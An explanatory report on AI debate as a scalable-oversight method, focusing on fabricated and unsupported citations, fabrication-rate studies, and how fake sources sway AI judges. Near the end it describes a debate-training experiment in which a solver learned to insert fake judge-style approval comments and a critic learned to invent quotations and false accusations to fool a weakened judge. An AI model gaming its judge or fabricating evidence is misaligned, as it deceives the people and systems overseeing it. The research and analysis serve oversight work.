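# Checking the citations of AI debaters: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

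## Why do AI debaters cite sources, and how can a citation fail?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who have to check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which training then rewards. The judge usually knows less than the debaters, so they support their claims by citing scientific papers, web pages or passages in a document. A citation can help the judge reach the right answer, but only if the source exists and supports the claim. Language models, which would do the debating, sometimes invent sources or cite real ones that don't support their claims.

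### The debate game

People can train an AI system with feedback, approving good answers and rejecting bad ones, but only on tasks where they can tell the two apart. For harder tasks, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI debaters. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss. Each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning through self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. After training, the system can state its answer without running the debate.

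A companion post, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument. The method relies on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and both debaters learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Experiments are needed to find out whether the claim is true in a given setting.

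Their example is a choice of holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply raises something the judge had overlooked, and the exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, the judge can decide from this single line of argument without seeing every argument about every destination, because either debater would have chosen a better line if there were one.

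Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means fast. Alone, H can answer the questions q in the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer x and H only has to check it, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), and H can answer questions in the larger class NP, which contains P. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of turns, H can decide every question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

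The judge, H, doesn't become more powerful during the debate and still has to evaluate the last statement correctly. This makes the analogy weaker for debates about the world. In the holiday example, the last statement is about a passport office's processing times. Somebody has to look up whether two weeks is right, because the judge can't work it out by reasoning.

For questions that involve more material than a judge can read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, but they add that debate only works "if this revealed context cannot be a lie". In their experiment, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of it. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the experiment met that condition. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an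 honest and a dishonest debater, each committed in advance to one digit, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games.

A debater that cites a paper has such a means because it writes the reference itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

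### Consultancy, or debate without the opponent

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can question the adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time. Everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), because one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

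In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters, consultants and judges were all people. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories, of which they could read only the short excerpts that the debaters quoted. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and there was no opposing debater to present it. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations.

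Newer models do better, at least with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, whereas consultancy brought no improvement. Weaker AI models acting as judges gained little in most settings and sometimes lost accuracy. An opponent seems to help human judges, but 57.6% accuracy is still far from reliable.

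### Evidence as a safeguard

An opponent and a requirement to present evidence are both meant to keep debaters honest. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) described a version of debate in which the reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the debater for B a small penalty. On its own, this rewards whatever persuades the judge. Bowman says trained debaters would not simply make things up because they have to present evidence for their factual claims. Depending on the question, this might be a link to a scientific paper, or code that the judge can run to check that it does what the debater promised. The judge should stay at 50-50 unless the case is fully satisfactory, even if one side argued much better. Bowman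 accepts that many debates would then end without a clear verdict.

This argument holds only if someone checks the evidence. The reward itself doesn't distinguish a real link from an invented one, so if the judge never opens the link, either can raise the judge's confidence equally well, and training does nothing to favour the real one. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, Bowman acknowledged that the method is then "crucially relying on the human to check everything", including whether the evidence really comes from its stated source. Bowman also conceded that this makes reliable debates very expensive to run, which raises the problem of who should pay for the checks.

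Code is relatively easy to check, since the judge runs it and sees the output. A link to a paper proves little until somebody opens the paper, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. The interface that Michael and colleagues built did a small part of this work by highlighting verbatim quotations from the story in yellow, so the judge could trust the wording. This requires the system to have the text already. For open-ended questions, they expect debaters to need links to web pages, and a link alone doesn't assure the judge that a quotation is accurate. The opponent may be able to expose a bad citation, but only if it can open the source too. Otherwise it can only voice a doubt, which a dishonest opponent could also do about a good citation.

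### Four ways a citation can fail

In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether a hospital should guarantee its nurses longer rest between shifts. The debater in favour cites a sleep study of 412 nurses, "Harmon and Reyes, 2019", and writes that longer rest cut errors by 40%. The judge sees this same sentence in every case below, but the facts behind it change.

| Failure | The facts behind the nurse citation | What a checker must have in hand |
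|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | No such paper | An index of publications |
| The source exists, but its details are wrong | The study is real, but other authors published it in 2016 | An index, with some tolerance for near matches |
| The source does not support the claim | The paper found a fall of 14%, which was not statistically significant (chance alone could easily explain it) | The full text |
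| The source supports the claim, but the citation is selective | The paper found 40%, but three larger studies found no effect | The wider literature |

A fabricated citation, one to a paper that does not exist, seldom looks odd. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), researchers inspected such references by hand and found that language models had paired respectable journals and conferences with titles that appear in no index, assembled author lists from surnames common in the field, and produced correctly formatted identifiers that lead nowhere. Each part looks right on its own, but the combination matches no real paper. A judge with some knowledge of the field may even find the familiar names reassuring. An existence check, which looks for the source in an index, avoids this problem because it does not depend on how plausible the reference looks.

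The line between an invented source and a real one with wrong details is less clear than the table suggests. Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the main fault was total fabrication in 66 of them and partly corrupted details in 27, but all 100 also had secondary faults.

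Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put medical questions to three chatbots with web search and accepted a flawed reference if the remaining details pointed to one specific study. By that standard, 3.0% of 7,676 matched citations had wrong details, and another 23 citations led to no real publication. The distinction matters to the judge of a debate, because a judge given the wrong authors and year can still find and read the nurse study, perhaps after a few minutes of searching. A checker that insists on a perfect match would reject the study as a fabrication.

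Once the cited paper has been found, a support check tests whether it backs the specific claim. People also cite papers that don't support their claims, and medical researchers have long studied how often this happens. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) define a quotation error as a reference that does not support the authors' claim. They found 46 studies of such errors, covering 32,000 quotations and references.

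*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists nine categories of mismatch between a citation and its source. Some, such as a changed number or a reversed finding, are visible in a simple comparison. Others require an understanding of the source. For example, the citing sentence may extend a result about Twitter to all social media, or add a second claim that the source doesn't address. The nurse citation changes 14% to 40% and also omits the warning that the result may be due to chance. A checker that compared only the figures would miss the omission. Reading the abstract may not be enough if the relevant result appears only in the body of the paper.

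Selective citation is the hardest failure to catch, because the citation itself passes every check. None of the nine categories covers it. In human debating, the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), which sets the rules for school contests in the United States, penalises distorted and non-existent evidence but lists no violation for leaving out contrary studies. The problem is well known in medicine. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) traced how reviews cited four trials of fat-controlled diets for patients with heart disease. One trial, from Oslo, supported the diets and the other three did not. Between 1969 and 1984, 28 reviews concluded that the trial evidence favoured the diets, and 23 of them (82%) cited only the Oslo trial. A reader who looked up that trial would have found that it was real and that its author did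 draw that conclusion.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. In the 2019 lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the speaker recalls leaving a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two without noticing, despite having worked with its authors. Chatbots cite only part of the literature even when nobody has assigned them a side. Liu, Jin and colleagues compared chatbots' citations with Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies that bear on a medical question. On average, a single answer cited 39.2% of the studies in the matching review, and larger trials were more likely to be cited. A checker would need such a review to notice the three missing nurse studies, and for many questions no one has written one.

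Debaters are almost expected to cite one-sidedly, and the protocol relies on the opponent to name the three larger studies. That is an advantage over consultancy, but it depends on how good the opponent is. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict in Michael and colleagues' study, the debater with the correct answer had failed to make good use of important evidence, even though it came from a single short story that the debater had in full. The literature on nurses' sleep would be much harder to search. If the opponent does find the three studies, the judge has three more citations to check, any of which, for all the judge knows, could be invented.

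## How often do language models invent references, and why?

The risk that a debater's citation is invented depends largely on which model wrote it and whether that model could search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for models without search. Models with search seem to invent far fewer sources, but many of their citations still have dead links or wrong details.

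### Writing a reference without looking it up

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks a likely one. It writes references the same way. Suppose a debater without search needs a study on rest and nursing errors. The surname "Harmon" may come first because similar names appear in writing about sleep research. A co-author and a recent year then become likely, followed by title words such as "shift" and "fatigue" and a journal that publishes papers with such titles. The finished reference looks coherent because each part fits the parts before it, but the model never consults an index to check that the paper exists.

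The same process can produce a correct reference. If a paper's details appeared together in many training documents, the true continuation is also the most probable one. For a paper that appeared only once or twice, the model may get some details right and fill in the rest with typical but wrong names and words.

The errors that Topaz and colleagues recorded fit this account. They looked at 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those they could assess. Usually the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. This is likely because most texts mention a paper by its first author and year and seldom list the co-authors. Identifiers are even harder to predict because their digits are unrelated to the paper's subject. One model gave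 the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

Fabricated references in published work show similar mixtures. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations with the closest real papers found. The titles were often close to the real ones, with an average similarity of 62.4 out of 100, but the author lists seldom matched. Some were "Frankenstein" references, which combined fields from several papers. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies fake references from real manuscripts. Its categories include titles in which a related technical term replaces the right one, and correct author lists with an invented name added.

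### Why training may favour a guess

A model could avoid inventing references by admitting that it has none to give. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and tests discourage such admissions. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, and guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would be better only when the chance of being right was above 50%. The incentive to guess may be stronger with references if the grader, like a judge who never opens a link, doesn't look them up.

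Naboulsi looked for this effect by comparing models at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then teach it to answer requests, first by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and later by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Naboulsi took 12 versions of three openly available models, from the base to the finished product, and asked each version 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

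On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the finished ones. Part of this increase is because base models rarely cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

Changing the prompt had a large effect even when the model stayed the same. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained versions from 34.2% to 73.7%, or to 57.2% without a correction for checking errors. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it to only about 45%, so answer length can't explain the whole increase.

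Naboulsi also trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, such as their number, with no information about which ones existed. The grader preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared. Such a reward would therefore favour models that cite more, whether or not the sources are real.

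This doesn't prove that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to guess is strongest, and it wasn't. Most of the increase was also already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models do as they are asked, so a model asked for two citations supplies two even if it has none. Either explanation is bad for debate, because debaters are asked for evidence and may lose if they admit they have none. But the three models were fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

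### The March 2026 audit

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared ten commercially deployed models without search. Most were among the smaller models in their developer's range, and Naser left out specialised reasoning models and the largest systems. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. For each topic, Naser asked for the most influential papers and, separately, for significant advances since 2020, and repeated each request three times. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which may have pushed them towards guessing.

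The models produced 69,557 citations. Naser's software searched for each one in three databases of scholarly publications (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the closest match from 0 to 100. Title similarity made up 60% of the score, and the authors and the year 20% each. Naser counted a citation as real if its closest match scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise.

That strict threshold has a large effect on the results. Citations scoring from 65 to 79 make up 58.3% of those Naser counts as hallucinated. When another model searched the web for 75 of them, it classified 71 as real papers. Counting the whole group as real lowers the overall fabrication rate from 41.7% to about 17%. The model also classified 8 of 75 sampled citations scoring below 65 as real.

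| Model | Fabrication rate, strict threshold (80) | Fabrication rate, looser threshold (65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
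| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser threshold probably better estimates the share of sources that don't exist, because the strict one also counts many real papers cited with wrong details. By either measure, GPT-5-mini did best, and the larger model did better than the smaller one in both the GPT-5 and Llama 4 families. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini fabricated much less than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Claude Haiku 3.5.

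The rate also varied by field. By the strict count, it was 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that this reflects the training data, since AI researchers put much of their work online for free while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

The models fabricated references more often when asked for recent papers than for classic ones (74.1% against 55.0%), possibly because recent papers appear in fewer training documents or came out after the training data ended. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, though, and Naser doesn't explain why. The direction of the difference is more reliable than the figures, because all ten models did worse on recent papers.

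Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics without being asked for references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. The control can't support that conclusion because its instructions told the models not to cite anything, so it shows that models can follow such an instruction. Naboulsi's neutral prompt neither requested nor prohibited citations, and about a third of the post-trained models' answers still contained a fabricated one, although the questions were about particular papers and cases.

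### Prompts and filters that help

Some prompt changes reduce the number of doubtful citations. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. A debater given this instruction might cite less, but its training would still reward winning, and an opponent that kept citing could look better prepared.

Naser tested filters that work after the model has answered. The databases confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one of the ten models gave, and 95.6% of those that at least three gave. Repeating the question to a single model worked nearly as well: 88.9% of the citations that appeared in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. True details tend to recur because models learned them from the training data, while an invented reference can come out differently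 each time.

These filters would discard every citation that came up only once, though more than a quarter of those were real. They would probably also favour famous papers, which the models already tend to cite. The median real paper the models cited had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. If the best evidence in a debate were a sound but little-known study, a filter might remove it.

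A model's internal activity may also help identify fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on one small model's real and fabricated citations. When given one real and one fabricated citation from new questions, the probe ranked the fabricated one as more suspect about 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first probe's success shows that the model's activity differs between real and fabricated citations, but not that the model knows which are fake.

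### Newer models and older figures

Topaz and colleagues included larger and newer models than Naser did. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no paper in any of four indexes. By this standard, 55.4% of all responses were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail.

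Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and had a rate of 13.0%, although it often got the co-authors wrong. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, 98.4%. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

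The newest model in that test dates from May 2026, so these figures may not hold for later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a related test in which models answer factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. This test covers facts in general, not references, but it suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily more cautious.

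Older figures are mainly of historical interest. Naser reviews earlier studies, starting with one from 2023 in which Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In a later study of mental health topics, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders. Another study found rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries.

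These studies used different models and topics, and researchers also disagree about what to count. Naboulsi treats a real paper with the wrong year as real, whereas Shi and colleagues label a reference fake if any main field doesn't match, allowing for some variation in names and dates. Naboulsi counts answers that contain at least one fabrication, so a model that lists ten references has more chances to fail than one that lists two. Refusals also affect the rate, as the two figures for Claude Opus 4.8 show. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

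### What web search changes

A model with search can copy a reference from a page it has just retrieved instead of rebuilding it from memory. Wholly invented references then seem to become rare, as they were among the medical chatbots that Liu, Jin and colleagues tested.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from three AI systems of mid-2025, leaving out any that a human researcher had also found. Of these, 3% were fabricated and 64% had at least one wrong detail. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches in several steps before writing a report, fabricated none, and 78% of its references had no errors. The plain chat model ChatGPT-4o fabricated one, but 76% of its references had errors. Search may therefore help as much with getting the details right as with making sure the source exists.

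Web addresses are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links that ten models and research agents gave as citations. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. The researchers classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it didn't. They classed 3% to 13% of all links as hallucinated. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed. The source may also be real even if the address is invented, since the model may have retrieved a page and written its address incorrectly.

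Systems that searched more sometimes gave worse links. Google's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, of which 3.5% were hallucinated. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't see inside either system. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any of the dead links, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses without retrieving anything.

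Search also doesn't guarantee that the model reads the page correctly. The model can give a real, working link for a claim that the page contradicts, and only checking the claim against the page will reveal the error.

### Invented quotations from real texts

A model can also name a real source and invent a quotation from it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of how models respond to impossible programming requests, gives an example from gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. One of the model's hallucinated answers included a quotation attributed to Intel's processor manual. The manual exists, so searching for its title wouldn't reveal the problem.

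In the nurse debate, a debater might cite the real sleep study but add an invented quotation from it about patient safety. An index of publications would confirm that the study exists, and the judge might trust a quotation more than a paraphrase. Checking the quotation requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall.

It is much less clear how often models invent quotations than how often they invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes the problem but leaves measuring it to future work. Naser checked only bibliographic details, as did Topaz and colleagues. A debater with search might rarely invent sources but still misquote real ones.

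## Do fabricated citations win over judges, and does debate training teach them?

A debater gains from an invented source only if the judge believes it. Experiments show that fake citations change AI judges' verdicts, though not always in favour of the answer that cites them. Some models seem less likely to accept a claim when it comes with a reference, even if the claim is true. Training can also teach debaters to fabricate. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a debater learned to invent quotations when researchers weakened the judge.

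### Adding a fake citation to an answer

The simplest test is to have a judge choose between two answers, then add a fake citation to one of them and ask again. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Justice or Prejudice?* with 150 questions and six AI judges of the time. Another model invented the citation, such as a textbook with an author, year and page number, without changing the content of the answer. The robustness rate was the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Some verdicts change by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Ye and colleagues therefore also had the judges repeat unaltered comparisons, and called the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate.

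GPT-4o gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time when nothing had changed, but 78.7% of the time after a fake citation appeared. The gap was 24 points for ChatGPT, 5 points for Claude 3.5 and 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo, whose verdicts were less stable even without a fake citation. With only 150 questions, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The robustness rate counts changed verdicts in either direction, so it doesn't by itself show that the citations helped. But Ye and colleagues found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones, in their written explanations. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

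### True claims with invented sources

A much larger experiment from June 2026, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), had a less expected result. It combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, in all four pairings, and also presented each claim without a citation for comparison. The 110,282 claims came from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded to them, and another model, which had the right answers, marked each response as correct or not.

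In an earlier benchmark, Mao and colleagues (2025) paired fabricated citations only with false claims. The citations led models to make more errors, as one would expect if models trust sources. Khurana and colleagues found this pattern in only three of their seven models. But when they attached fabricated citations to true claims, all seven made more errors, often by denying the claim.

| Model | Error rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise compared with no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
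|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear effect |

Fabricated citations made the first three models in the table do worse on true claims and better on false ones, as if a citation were a reason for doubt. On false claims, they cut Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate by 6.5 points and Llama's by 13.9. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to the authority of the citation, but a model that deferred to a citation would accept the claim, which is the right response to a true one. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did worse on both kinds of claim,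 which neither trust nor suspicion can explain alone. The two Gemma models differ greatly in size but reacted in the same direction, so a model's reaction may depend on how its developer trains it.

Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points, so detecting fakes doesn't fully explain the errors. The comparison is weakest for general knowledge, where the error rates were highest, because the "real" citations there belonged to unrelated papers. The figures may also overstate how often models denied a true claim, because the model that marked the responses saw details of the source as well as the right answer and may have marked some responses wrong for repeating a fake citation.

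An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The format of the citation mattered more than the journal's prestige. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, and giving only an author and a year was the safest for six.

The models in this experiment responded to single claims rather than choosing between two debaters, so the results measure wrong answers, not debate verdicts. If judges react the same way, a fabricated citation could also make a debater lose when arguing for the right answer. In the nurse debate, even if longer rest does reduce errors, a judge that grew suspicious of "Harmon and Reyes, 2019" might reject the claim along with the source.

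### Warning the judge

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied choices between a right and a wrong answer to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions. A separate model added invented studies and academic jargon to the wrong answer and made the right one sound casual or unsure. For a question about what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, the wrong answer cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that the phone dies, while the right answer said that nothing in particular happens and gave no source.

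The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to warn the judge beforehand that fake citations and jargon don't make an answer more correct. The other was self-critique, in which the judge checked its first decision for bias and then decided again.

| Judge | Right verdicts, no remedy | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
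| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Without a remedy, the Gemma model did about as well as chance. Yin and colleagues give no figures for the original answers, and they also reworded the right answers, so the citations alone may not explain all of the errors. A second test suggests that the citations and jargon caused most of them. In that test, the wrong answers sounded certain but cited nothing, the right answers again sounded unsure, and the same judges were right 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time, in the order of the table.

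The warning worked better than self-critique for all three judges, though the difference was tiny for gpt-oss-120b. Of the 106 wrong verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 gave without a remedy, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. When self-critique failed, the judge had typically identified the claim as false but still found no bias in its verdict, because the answer was relevant to the question. For example, one question asked what link Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The wrong answer said that the paper had documented a link with vaccination. In its review, the judge noted that the paper was fraudulent and that the journal had retracted it, but kept its verdict because this answer addressed the question more directly. An existence check wouldn't have helped, since Wakefield's paper is real.

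The warning may work less well in debates. It told the judge to ignore whether an answer had references, which was always good advice in this test because only the wrong answers had them. Yin and colleagues didn't test whether a warned judge would also dismiss a sound citation for a right answer. Their judges could also use their own knowledge of popular misconceptions, whereas a judge that ignored every reference in the nurse debate would have little else to base a decision on.

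All of these experiments tested AI judges. People may react differently, and the evidence on them is less direct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who showed that training on human feedback can reward output that is convincing but factually wrong. This suggests that people can be poor judges of confident falsehoods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a fake citation.

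### Training against a weak judge

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the fake citation. In training, a model can learn to make false claims of its own if they convince the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied reward hacking with competition mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that didn't learn during the experiment. In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. This resembles consultancy, except that the model chose its own answer.

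In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Neither the debaters nor the judge could search the web, run code or use a calculator.

The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress, apart from one comparison run. They measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

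MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejected. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepted, and FN is the number of right ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. Plain accuracy could be misleading here, because a judge that accepted almost everything would score well whenever most solutions were right.

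Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of a critic who found no flaws. It did this in about 90% of cases after 30% of the training and in almost all cases after 60%. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% in a run that rewarded right answers directly. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on right answers. The stability is more useful than the 2-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that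 keeps working if they train for too long.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the normal learning rate (the size of each training step) for debates, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Other changes to the set-up didn't help. Reward hacking came faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and using a critic that didn't learn along with the solver brought no improvement.

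*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had earlier reported a benefit from debate training on reading comprehension questions, but the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. The DeepMind solver could choose its answer, so the experiment could test whether debate leads a model to better answers as well as whether it helps the judge.

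### What the critic learned

The critic had instructions to be honest and to confirm that a solution was right if it found no serious flaw. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from votes against the solution. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording in the problem, but this seldom won a majority of the votes.

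The normal judge saw through some bluffs. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself when it applied a rule about geometric sequences. The judge worked through the algebra, found no error and accepted the solution.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs. It routinely invented direct quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The bluffs easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't count them, so the share of critiques with a fabricated quotation is unknown.

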